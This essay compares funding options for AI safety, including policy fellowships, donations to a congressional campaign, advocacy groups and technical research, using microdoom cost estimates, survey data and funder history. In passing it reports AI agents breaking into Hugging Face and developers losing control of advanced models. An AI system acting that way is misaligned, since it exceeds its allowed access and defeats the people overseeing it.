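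New York's legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, and big technology companies were spending heavily to stop this one. Neyman says Bores got it through by using up favours he had earned as an unusually effective legislator. If so, Δp depended largely on one politician, and no grant to a think tank would have had the same effect. That is the main reason people in AI safety later wanted to send him to Congress.

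### What policy fellowships produce

A fellowship places someone interested in AI safety near many decisions, most of which the funder can't foresee, rather than targeting a particular bill.

There is little published data on outcomes. Horizon's 100% retention rate isn't comparable to the 80% that MATS reports, because Horizon's figure counts jobs in public service, which may not involve AI at all.

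Neyman guesses that a funder could create one extra career in AI governance, focused on existential risk, for $500,000 to $1 million, though he calls this a wild guess. He assumes that a low two-digit percentage of fellows end up in such a career because of the fellowship. Open Philanthropy's 2022 round cost about $191,000 per fellow, by the earlier estimate. At that rate, an extra career costs $1 million if about 19% of fellows owe their careers to the programme, and $500,000 if 38% do. His upper figure therefore looks more realistic than his lower one, at least for full-time paid placements.

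Displacement probably matters less for policy fellowships than for technical ones, where it could wipe out much of the value. A congressional office that doesn't take a Horizon fellow will probably take a generalist, or nobody. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer can spare 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A fellow who works on AI full-time for a year spends as many hours on it as 4,000 such staffers. More hours don't necessarily mean more influence, though, and a junior fellow may spend many of them answering letters.

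GovAI's fellowships in AI governance are harder to assess, because a fellow who writes policy papers may influence a law only years later, through other people. But GovAI has more than enough applicants to compare its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, as Thomas-Walters proposed.

Advocacy has almost no training programmes. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy counted more than ten fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research and none that lead directly into advocacy. Most of the field's advocates have at least ten years of experience, so a new programme would have few junior jobs for its graduates. It might first have to place them with groups that lobby on other issues.

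### Pricing a seat in Congress

Donors can also try to change who makes policy decisions by giving to politicians and political action committees (PACs). In an October 2025 comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Stein-Perlman said that some of these gifts seemed "5x as impactful as the best c4s". People have since repeated the number, but it is one adviser's impression, and he didn't name the opportunities or show a calculation. He offered details privately to people who could give at least $20,000.

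Neyman published his reasoning in full. He wrote on the day Bores announced that he was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, a seat so safely Democratic that the primary would decide it. He gave Bores a 20% chance and estimated the value of extra money in four steps:

1. There was a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. That works out at roughly $190,000 for each percentage point added to his chance of winning.
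3. Money on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money in 2026, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. The price of a percentage point fell to about $75,000.
4. A large fundraising total might provoke the industry's super PACs (committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with a candidate). Allowing 10% for this brought the price to $85,000.

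He then estimated how much a win for Bores would reduce existential risk. He thought the risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed perhaps a tenth of that difference to Congress, and thought Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result to allow for the chance that Bores would later hold higher office or have influence in other ways, which gives 5% × 10% × 2% × 2, or 1 in 5,000. That is 200 microdooms for the equivalent of $8.5 million, or about 24 per $1 million.

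The estimate includes an unusual way for spending on policy to fund technical work. Members of Congress can sometimes direct small parts of very large spending bills, and Neyman expected Bores to bring in about $50 million a year for research on existential risk from AI. If he was right, one year of that funding would be almost six times the $8.5 million, though he thought the government's grants would be less useful than the best private ones.

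In *Epistemic spot check*, Dickens independently checked the cost side of the model by rebuilding it with ranges instead of single numbers. He found the structure reasonable, but his middle 50% range for money given later in 2025 was $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. Most of the spread came from the cost of a vote. Neyman had tripled a $100 rule of thumb, for which he admitted he had no good source. Dickens quickly searched the literature and found results consistent with it but far from precise. If a win is still valued at 200 microdooms, his range is about 5 to 56 microdooms per $1 million.

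Dickens left out the second half of the chain, from winning the seat to lowering the risk, because it is much harder to model, but the answer depends on it just as much. If Bores would have made Congress 0.2% better instead of 2%, the estimated risk reduction per dollar would be ten times smaller, and no study could determine which figure is right.

Political gifts have another drawback that research grants don't: they are public, and an administration may refuse to hire people who gave to the other party. Neyman estimated a 10% chance that a gift would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job they would otherwise get, and a 20% chance for a governance researcher. He thought the gift was worth it for most technical researchers, since few of them will ever apply. He considered it a close call for governance researchers, and advised a junior policy researcher with no record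 of donations not to give. A funder who pays to train policy staff and also encourages them to donate could undo some of the benefit of that training.

### How the race ended

Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman supported, beat Bores by about 39% to 35% in the primary on 23 June 2026, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Super PACs on the safety side spent more than $19 million for him, most of it from a group with indirect funding from Anthropic. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher.

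Even Bores's supporters thought he was more likely to lose than win. In April, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* had raised his chance of winning to only 30%. If another analyst had given him a 10% chance, the loss would slightly favour that analyst, who would have put the chance of a loss at 90% rather than 70%. A single race can't provide much stronger evidence of who forecasts well.

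The race is more informative about the price of votes. If turnout was near the 90,000 of recent primaries, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes. At the original price of $300 each, $19 million would have bought 63,000 votes, twice as many as he received, so that price clearly doesn't hold for the nineteenth million. By April, Neyman thought $3,500 would win about five votes, or $700 each, because so much money had entered the race. The advantage of early giving was also gone, and raising Bores's chance of winning by a percentage point cost nearly $350,000, around four times the price on the first day. At that price, if a win is worth 200 microdooms, $1 million buys about 6, though Neyman had also come to think a win would be worth more.

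Neyman underestimated the opposition. He had guessed that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, would spend about $2 million if a strong start drew it in, but it spent four times that. Dickens had suspected that the 10% allowance was too low. But the attacks may have helped Bores. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when the super PAC entered the race and a 31% chance the day before the vote, after months of national coverage of the billionaires who were trying to stop him.

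The industry's main aim in spending $8 million against Bores may have been to deter other legislators from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Bores had warned of this effect. Neyman heard from friends in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid safety positions. If members followed this advice, the spending affected far more than one seat, and a Bores victory would have too.

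The general election in November complicated that picture. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the safety-minded network Public First spent more than $63 million over the midterms, and that ten of its 17 candidates won. The winners include Wiener, whose campaign Neyman had ranked just behind Bores's, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. If the money decided a quarter of the ten wins, each extra seat cost about $25 million. That figure is an average over a very expensive campaign, so it isn't directly comparable to Neyman's $8.5 million, which was extrapolated from the first few dollars spent.

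Leading the Future had a better record, with 41 winners among 48 candidates, but many of them had safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote, and the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of them. Legislators who feared the industry's money in June had less reason to fear it in November. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a very good night for Democrats everywhere, so we can't tell from the results how much of this came from AI.

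### Why advocate now?

Funding a lobbying group is a longer investment than funding a candidate. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argues that funders should make that investment now rather than wait for more research, because he says the field already knows enough to pick some good policies. In his view, before a company releases a model that cost a billion dollars, it should have to check with somebody else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, or at least with an employee who has legal whistleblower protection. People can disagree about which of these is best and still prefer any of them to nothing.

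He backs this with a rough calculation. The strict regime his group proposed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He values a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. On these figures, the regime pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by about one in a million each year.

This threshold is so low that compliance costs hardly matter to anyone who takes the risk seriously. But the calculation doesn't show that the regime would meet it. A policy that raised the risk by two in a million would fall far short, so the argument shifts from r to h.

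Green-Lowe thinks advocates gain nothing by waiting. He argues that industry lobbyists will notice a serious bill whenever it appears. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 lobbyists at the federal level in 2024. He also argues that advocates learn mostly by doing the work, since writing another white paper won't help them meet senior Senate staff, and that beginners can practise on state laws or less controversial bills. His point about skills is persuasive, but his point about opposition is less so. Even if some opposition is inevitable, its size can change, and in the Bores race it grew quickly around one target.

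The Center for AI Policy is the closest thing to a test of his approach. In two years its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional offices and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers. Three offices accepted edits it suggested for draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office more powers. The group also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. We can't determine Δp from this record, and the former employee who compiled it says nobody really knows what impact the group had.

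The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The former employee at first blamed the funders, as Green-Lowe does, but several people who knew the funders told him the group's own failings mattered more. It had hired too fast, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lost two of its founding staff early. He now thinks both explanations are partly true. He says few funders reject advocacy outright, but many set a very high bar for it because they worry that a weak group will use up the time officials have for the subject or do lasting damage. No one he spoke to thought this group had done net harm.

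### How policy work can backfire

The most fundamental worry about damage is that a policy could succeed and still make things worse, which Muehlhauser calls "sign uncertainty". Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might let countries with lower standards take the lead. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, for an expected cost of $25,000 per unit. If a quarter of those successes instead caused 100 units of harm each, the expected benefit would fall from 40 units to 20 and the cost per unit would double to $50,000.

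He wrote that when the field was young, but by 2023 he had a list of policies that he tentatively thought would help. Green-Lowe thinks even "tentatively" is too weak. He argues that companies are bluffing when they threaten to leave the country, since they already pay very high costs to stay in places like San Francisco. Green-Lowe is probably right that a modest audit rule won't make a laboratory move to China, but this is less certain for a licensing system that could stop a model's release.

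The two kinds of policy need separate estimates. Suppose licensing has a 65% chance of cutting risk by 1,000 microdooms and a 35% chance of raising it by the same amount, while whistleblower protection has a 95% chance of cutting risk by 400 and a 5% chance of raising it by 400. The expected reduction is then 300 microdooms for licensing and 360 for whistleblower protection. The milder policy is also likely to be easier to pass. A funder who is unsure whether ambitious policies would help or harm can therefore still support milder ones, along the lines of SB 53.

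Partisan backlash can also sink a good policy. If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party has a reason to oppose it, and most federal laws need votes from both. Green-Lowe thinks about four hours of training per person can keep advocates from sounding partisan, and he wants every bill to have sponsors from both parties. That may work in private meetings, but election spending is much more visible. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains that Public First tries to stay balanced by funding separate Democratic and Republican affiliates. But after the midterms, the chair of the progressive caucus called for the new Democratic majority in the House to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Training lobbyists won't stop Republicans from hearing that as an attack on their donors.

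Advocates answer that AI was going to become a political issue anyway, so only the polarisation they add counts towards h. That seems right, and it suggests that advocates who join once the issue is already partisan do less harm than those who join earlier, though they may also achieve less.

Bad rules can also last, because Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year session on average. A badly designed law could still bind regulators long after the technology has changed. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Green-Lowe's group preferred to have an expert office update the technical thresholds. A sunset clause ends good laws as readily as bad ones, so it helps only if a future Congress can tell them apart better than chance. An office that can revise the rules avoids this problem, but it gives companies another place to lobby.

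Governments are sometimes uninterested in AI safety. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. France held the next major meeting in the series in early 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, where the US vice president said he hadn't come to talk about safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests three things advocates can do in such a period. They can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can propose measures that officials want for other reasons, such as preparing for cyberattacks on infrastructure, provided those reasons are genuine. Or they can draft policies in advance, ready for when an incident revives interest.

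The third option changes how a funder should interpret a run of failures. If a group costs $1 million a year and the chance of a real opening is 20% in any year, the funder should expect to spend $5 million by the time the first one arrives, with almost no results until then. The group then has to make a large enough difference to justify the whole $5 million.

The Center for AI Policy had described itself as building relationships for a critical moment. It closed about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By November 2026, two-thirds of voters in an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit said AI would do society more harm than good.

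## Which estimates put both sides on one scale?

Training and policy can both be measured in microdooms, and the estimates so far overlap, at 5 to 49 per $1 million for a student group and 5 to 56 for early gifts to Bores. But the two calculations use different assumptions about how large the risk is and what reduces it, so a funder can learn little from the overlap. A comparison is more useful if one person applies the same assumptions to both sides, which few people have tried. Michael Dickens made the most explicit attempt in 2024, when he was deciding where to donate his own money.

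### A donation as a deciding vote

Dickens writes in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* that he used to be even more pessimistic about AI policy than about alignment research. He had hoped research would grow as the dangers became more apparent, but concluded that it wasn't growing fast enough. Meanwhile, to his surprise, politicians had begun to take AI safety seriously. When he wrote, he was 80% confident that policy was the more promising approach.

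Dickens models a donation like a vote, which changes an election only if the result would otherwise have been a tie. He assumes alignment takes a fixed but unknown sum of money to solve, so a donation matters only if everyone else's spending would have fallen just short of that sum. If the cost were $10 billion and the world were going to spend just under $10 billion, a donation would be extremely valuable. His median guesses are much bleaker, with a cost of about $100 billion and spending of about $1 billion.

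If he were confident in those guesses, money for alignment research would be almost worthless. But his ranges for the two numbers are wide and overlap heavily. Alignment might be far cheaper than he thinks, or the world might spend far more on it, so a donation has some chance of closing the gap.

With his inputs, a dollar for policy does about three times as much good as a dollar for technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio above 1,000. Technical research comes out ahead for someone who thinks there is close to an even chance of solving alignment without any government intervention.

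Dickens says he decided to donate to policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that decision. He would have changed his beliefs only if he had found no reasonable way to make the model fit them. The threefold lead is therefore poor evidence that policy is better, since a donor who preferred research could have built the same model and stopped adjusting it at a different point. The model is useful for making the disagreement precise, because it shows which beliefs a donor would need to prefer one side.

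The same post includes a cruder comparison, also with made-up numbers, in which well-directed policy work produces 5 points of good and average AI safety work produces 1. The comparison is uneven because it assumes only the policy work is well chosen. A donor who can pick out good policy groups might also be able to pick out good research groups, or hire someone who can, and the gap would then be smaller.

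### How unsure is unsure enough?

A simplified version of the model shows why the ratio can jump from 3 to more than 1,000. Take the natural logarithm of the cost of alignment divided by total spending. Research succeeds if this number is zero or less. Suppose it follows a normal distribution centred on ln(100), about 4.6, which matches Dickens's medians. The chance that a small gift is decisive depends on the height of the curve at zero, the tipping point. Relative to the peak, that height is

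exp(−(ln 100)² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how unsure the donor is. If σ is 1, a result one standard deviation from the median differs from it by a factor of 2.7. If σ is 2, the factor is 7.4.

| σ | Height at the tipping point, relative to the peak | Chance that planned spending is enough | Chance that 1% more spending is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 | 2 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
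| 2 | 0.07 | 1% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 6% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 12% | 1 in 2,000 |

Lowering σ from 2 to 1 makes the same gift about 1,400 times less likely to matter, even if the median guesses stay the same. Two donors could agree that alignment will probably cost a hundred times what the world will spend, and still disagree completely about whether to fund it because they assume different values of σ. Hardly anyone who argues about alignment funding states the value they assume.

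The third column helps check how pessimistic Dickens is about technical research. His three-to-one lead for policy fits someone who gives research a modest chance, even though he writes that he doesn't think it is going to work. Someone nearly certain that it would fail would have a low σ and would find policy thousands of times better.

A σ of 4 also roughly reproduces his reversal, if a policy grant helps only when alignment research would otherwise fail. Moving to even odds that planned spending is enough nearly doubles the value of extra research and cuts the chance that policy is needed from 88% to 50%. Together, these changes take policy from three times as valuable as research to slightly less valuable. With a σ of 2, research would become more valuable than policy at a much lower chance of planned spending being enough, about 4%.

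The spending figure is also out of date. Dickens expected the world to spend about $1 billion in total, but philanthropists alone expect to give AI safety $1.85 billion in 2026, some of it for governance, and companies also pay for their own research. Suppose median spending is now $10 billion and the cost is still $100 billion. The field is closer to the tipping point, but each dollar is a tenth as large a share of the total. If the uncertainty is all about the cost, the value of a dollar falls to about a sixth with a σ of 4 and to about three-quarters with a σ of 2, but rises nearly 300-fold with a σ of 1. So the growth in funding is a reason for donors to give less to alignment if they are very unsure what it will cost, and more if they are fairly sure.

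### A year for everyone, or fifty recruits

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (November 2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many technical people should try to delay dangerous AI instead of working on the core problems of alignment, because a delay gives every alignment researcher more time. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on those problems.

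Suppose 1,000 people are doing alignment research. Delaying dangerous AI systems by a year adds 1,000 researcher-years. If a funder instead trains 50 more people five years before those systems arrive, they add at most 250 researcher-years, and fewer if they need time to learn. The delay therefore adds at least four times as much research time, and the recruits would match it only if they had 20 years to work.

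The same arithmetic applies to a single career. Someone who could do five years of average research adds five researcher-years. In a field of 1,000 researchers, that person would do as much good by delaying dangerous AI by 0.005 years, or a little under two days.

Larsen and his co-authors think time at the end is worth more than time now. By then the field should be larger and understand the problem better, and researchers would know which kind of AI system they had to align. They would also have AI assistants, which the post suggests could make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as it was in 2022. By contrast, CAIS uses a 20% annual discount for training programmes, which makes later research worth less.

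| Assumption | One year's delay | 50 recruits for five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of research counts equally | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| Research loses 20% of its value each year | 290 | 150 | 2 |
| AI assistants make the extra year five times as valuable | 5,000 | 250 | 20 |
| Researchers make good use of only a quarter of the delay | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| The attempt has a 10% chance of causing the delay | 100 | 250 | 0.4 |

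The last row matters most to funders because they can pay to train researchers, but a campaign they fund might not cause a delay. At the earlier illustrative figures of $64,000 to $160,000 per added researcher, 50 recruits would cost $3.2 million to $8 million. To match that, a campaign with the same budget would have to produce an expected delay of three months for every developer near the frontier.

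Paying researchers the $500,000 a year that CAIS assumes for a scientist would add $500 million for the extra 1,000 researcher-years and $125 million for the recruits' 250. The higher cost counts against delay if money is scarce, but it matters less if skilled people are scarcer than money, as they seem to be in 2026.

The post's second argument is about talent. Larsen and his co-authors find it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who buys time gives it to people who will use it much better. That is a good reason for a median researcher to switch to buying time, but a weaker reason to stop funding training. If one in a hundred current researchers and one in a hundred recruits are exceptional, talent multiplies the value of both options equally and the delay is still worth four times as much. The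 ratio grows only if exceptional people make up a smaller share of recruits than of the existing field.

In a footnote, Larsen and his co-authors estimated that each hour an alignment researcher spends on buying time gains between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They were already revising the calculation when they published it. They recommended that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, compared with the roughly 20% they thought were doing so.

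Not all of this counts in favour of governance grants, because much of the work in the post's main examples is technical. Those examples are model evaluations that might persuade a company to hold back a system, papers that demonstrate theoretical dangers in real models, and conversations with staff at AI companies. The post says its authors had little experience of interventions involving government. One reader thought that close to half the alignment community already met the post's definition. A funder who accepts the argument could act on it by paying for evaluations, without funding any lobbyists.

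### Would anyone use the time well?

Larsen, who co-wrote the post, expected many objections and thought the strongest was that delay might hold back the wrong companies. The developers most willing to listen to safety researchers would slow down first, and a less careful rival could overtake them. The post's guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors in 2022. By that estimate, a delay for the leaders alone could safely last about half a year. A longer delay for everyone would require regulation or an agreement between companies.

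Developers also get the extra year. If they spend it building data centres, AI might advance faster once the delay ends, and safety researchers would gain less than a year. Dickens doubts this would happen on a large scale. He cites a report on similar cases in other industries, none of which matched the sudden leap that people fear. He adds that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, which would slow the growth of computing power.

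Oliver Habryka, who assessed AI Safety Camp for a funder, had a more basic worry about the post. He thought most attempts to buy time would backfire, especially those by inexperienced people. In his view, telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. He also thought a community organised around political action would reason less honestly. Yet he counted buying time among the best uses of his own career. His objection is to sending thousands of people to do it, so it applies more to a large programme than to a few grants.

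*Ways to buy time* (2022), a sequel by Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, proposed outreach to AI researchers, among other things. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at an AI company, responded that he had asked at least 19 people for an argument for working on AI risk, and that by his standard only two gave one without a clear flaw. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could give such an argument. He worried that if wide outreach slowed AI at all, it would do so by spreading false beliefs about it. For the better proposals, such as safety standards, he thought people should join the teams inside AI companies already working on them.

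Shah was the only judge, and a legislator doesn't need an argument that would satisfy an alignment researcher. But his test still suggests that there were few good advocates in 2022, which would lower the return on a sudden increase in funding.

On the other side, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people in AI safety dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. Many of them assumed it would require an impossible amount of coordination and stopped thinking about it. The essay takes no strong view on whether any particular attempt is worthwhile. It criticizes people for considering it realistic to build a godlike machine but delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people.

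### The numbers in favour of technical work

The estimates that favour technical work are shorter than Dickens's model. The best-known one comes from a comment that a reader named Linch left on Akash's post. Linch counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. On that naive view, buying time is 100 times less efficient than research, so only someone who is 100 times better at buying time should switch.

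In a field of 300, one person's five years of research is worth as much as delaying AI progress by about six days. If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, persuading one of them to stop for five years delays it by about an hour and a half. A person would have to persuade about 100 of them to match the value of the research.

Other readers disputed the estimate. One thought that only about 3,000 people were really advancing the frontier, which would cut the number to persuade from 100 to 10. Another argued that the number of people building AI cancels out, because it makes research and delay harder to the same degree. Whether it cancels out depends on the method. Linch's number matters when developers must be persuaded one at a time, as with outreach to AI researchers. It matters much less for a law or a limit on computing power, which applies to all 30,000 at once. The estimate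 is therefore a good argument for research over outreach but a weak one for research over legislation.

Good research can help every researcher at once, just as delay does. An idea that made all 1,000 researchers 1% more productive for five years would add the equivalent of 50 researcher-years, as much as 18 days of delay. A tool that made them 20% more productive over the same period would match a full year's delay. One reader of the post made a similar point, that early ideas have more time to spread, and became less confident about buying time as a result. Few researchers will ever have an idea that valuable, but it is also rare for an advocate to delay AI by a year. Comparing the best advocacy with average research biases the result in favor of advocacy.

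Dickens's own model gives technical work the higher value for anyone who is fairly optimistic about alignment. Some leaders at a February 2026 summit on existential risk shared this optimism. They thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models. Others thought current models were still misaligned, and that the same faults would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones. A funder who agrees with the first group and accepts Dickens's other assumptions would get more value from funding technical research.

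In a 2022 model, one funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk and divides it each year between research and influence, where influence means any control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts as well as policy. In each scenario tested, the schedule that gave the best chance of a good outcome put about half the spending into research and half into influence. Spending on influence fell faster after 2030 because the model assumed that competition would make influence more expensive.

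The even split followed from guesses about diminishing returns, and the modellers warned that other guesses could easily change it. An economist who checked the model found errors that he thought made its numbers unreliable. He also doubted that modelling a single imaginary funder was a good guide for a real donor, who has to predict how others will respond. The result is best read as an example of the earlier point about complements, since a model in which research and influence support each other will rarely produce an answer that puts everything into one.

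### What Dickens and the field's leaders would fund

Dickens compared the options again in his 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, this time without a numerical model. He chose advocacy over technical research mainly because it was more neglected, but also because he had no special expertise in alignment and several large grantmakers were already looking for overlooked technical projects. These are sensible reasons for one analyst to leave alignment to others, but they don't show that a dollar for advocacy does more good. He set alignment aside before looking for projects, so the review couldn't have recommended any alignment projects.

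His argument from timing better distinguishes the two sides. Ideally, he writes, experts would spend 10 to 20 years studying AI policy, reach a consensus and then campaign for it. He cites forecasts that give a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes society, within five to ten years. Much of the field's work is useful only if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. On this view, the field has invested too little in work that helps soon, even if long timelines are more likely.

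Dickens accepts that policy and research both look unlikely to prevent catastrophe. He favours policy because he is confident that alignment is nowhere near solved, but less sure what good regulation would take. He also saw a good chance that Congress would be friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections. He had found evidence that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and inferred that milder advocacy probably doesn't backfire either. But he admits that people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

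The leaders at the February 2026 summit gave a similar ranking. Organisers surveyed attendees before the event about risk, timelines and resources, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median year for an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033.

In one question, respondents could choose up to three sub-fields as "most important to direct significantly more resources to". The top tier was advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

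That is strong support for more governance funding, though less dramatic than it looks. If all 58 had chosen three options at random, each option would have got about 21%, so only three or four fewer people chose technical research than would have by chance. The question was also about extra resources, so someone who thought alignment research mattered most could still leave it out.

Respondents also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each type of risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. The risk of people using AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that most alignment research addresses, scored −0.14. Respondents who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Some of the shift towards governance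 therefore reflects worry about people seizing power, which alignment can't prevent because a perfectly obedient AI system would help them do it.

One critic found the marginal question confusing. Some respondents seemed to imagine increasing the whole budget, while others imagined moving money within a fixed one. He also thought the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion, which he guessed represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Widely read papers circulated before the event had also argued for more attention to human takeover. An organiser agreed that these effects were real but thought they were smaller than the critic claimed, partly because many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers.

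Technical work had a larger role in older interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. The main answers were technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Among the field's mistakes, some named campaigning for a pause and others named past neglect of policy. Interviewees were asked what would matter in total, while survey respondents were asked what deserved more. The same person could have given both answers, so the difference doesn't establish that opinion moved towards governance between 2023 and 2026.

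### The beliefs that decide it

A moderate change in one belief can cancel a threefold lead. The middle columns of the table below list beliefs that favour one side or the other, and the last column gives a change that would make the two sides roughly equal.

| Belief about | Favours technical work or training | Favours governance or delay | Change that levels the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Research has a good chance without government help | The cost is far above likely spending | From a 12% chance of success to nearly 50%, if σ is 4 |
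| Timelines | New researchers have a decade or more to work | Only a few years remain, but enough to pass a law | From 5 years to 20, for 50 recruits against a year's delay |
| Political receptiveness | Officials ignore the risk or industry blocks them | Officials would adopt binding rules if someone made the case | Policy's chance of success falls to a third |
| Adoption by companies | Companies would use a safety method once it existed | Companies would use it only if someone made them | From a 20% chance of adoption to 60% |

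The adoption row starts from a guess by Larsen and colleagues, who gave each of a set of proposed safety measures about a 20% chance of use if OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within a few years. At that rate, four out of five successful research projects would change nothing. Raising the chance to 60% would by itself triple the value of every technical grant. It would also leave less for policy to do, so the real tipping point is probably below 60%.

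Evidence on adoption is mostly anecdotal. Dickens cites OpenAI's promise to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment, and writes that a year later the heads of the alignment team complained that they had never received it. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to use any particular safety method.

Political receptiveness depends on who is asked. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute polls to inform policymakers, and agreeing with a pollster is easier than changing one's vote. Still, large majorities in both parties make public opinion less likely to be an advocate's main obstacle.

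Professionals seem less hopeful about what governments will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, 61% of whom put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Even so, one respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models. Most of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* were also pessimistic about governance. One of their main fears was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

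Such pessimism could mean that officials don't know about the risk, or that they understand it but fear industry money or want to stay ahead of China. Briefings are cheap and could do a lot of good if the problem is ignorance, but otherwise more of them will achieve little. The head of a think tank that briefs policymakers estimates that most of the few hundred most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, which would support the first explanation. The national security survey fits the second better, because its respondents took catastrophe seriously and some still expected safety to lose.

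Timelines are harder to assign to one side than the table suggests. With seven years left, roughly the summit's median, 50 recruits add 350 researcher-years, and a year's delay in a field of 1,000 is worth about three times as much. With two years left, the recruits add only 100 researcher-years and the delay is worth ten times as much, but a campaign that starts now might not get a law passed and enforced in time. Very short timelines therefore favour whatever can work within months, which might be a policy draft ready for the next crisis or a safety method that companies already want to use.

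These beliefs seem only weakly related. At the summit, people with shorter timelines gave somewhat higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was −0.25. Small disagreements can therefore add up in either direction. A funder who starts from Dickens's threefold lead for governance, but thinks companies are twice as likely to adopt safety methods and legislators are half as receptive, would put technical work ahead by a third.

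## How did the largest funder divide its money from 2015 to 2026, and why?

A funder can raise its governance budget because it has come to value that work more, or because it has hired someone to assess proposals, found better projects, received more money or faced fewer political obstacles. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given nearly all of these reasons. Other donors can learn about marginal value only from a change in how much the funder values the work, which is often the hardest reason to identify from its spending.

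### The case in 2015 and 2016

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, describes how Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015. Their account closely fits the three criteria.

The funder's judgment of importance depended on its 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought good outcomes were the most likely, but worried about the risks of developing such systems quickly.

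The area was also neglected by philanthropists. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. About 200 times as much philanthropic money is expected for 2026. Under logarithmic returns and a constant k, a dollar in 2017 would therefore have done about 200 times as much good as a dollar does now. But k has probably changed, because researchers can now test their ideas on capable models that didn't exist then.

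AI safety's weak point in 2015 was tractability. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes tractable areas as ones that offer clear opportunities to support progress, and AI safety had few of those. So the funder paid for academic research, helped set up institutions to study possible policy responses, and trained people to work on the problem. It gave grantees a lot of freedom, and many of them disagreed about what the risks were. This was sensible without knowing k for either side, since a trained researcher or a policy institute can change direction later.

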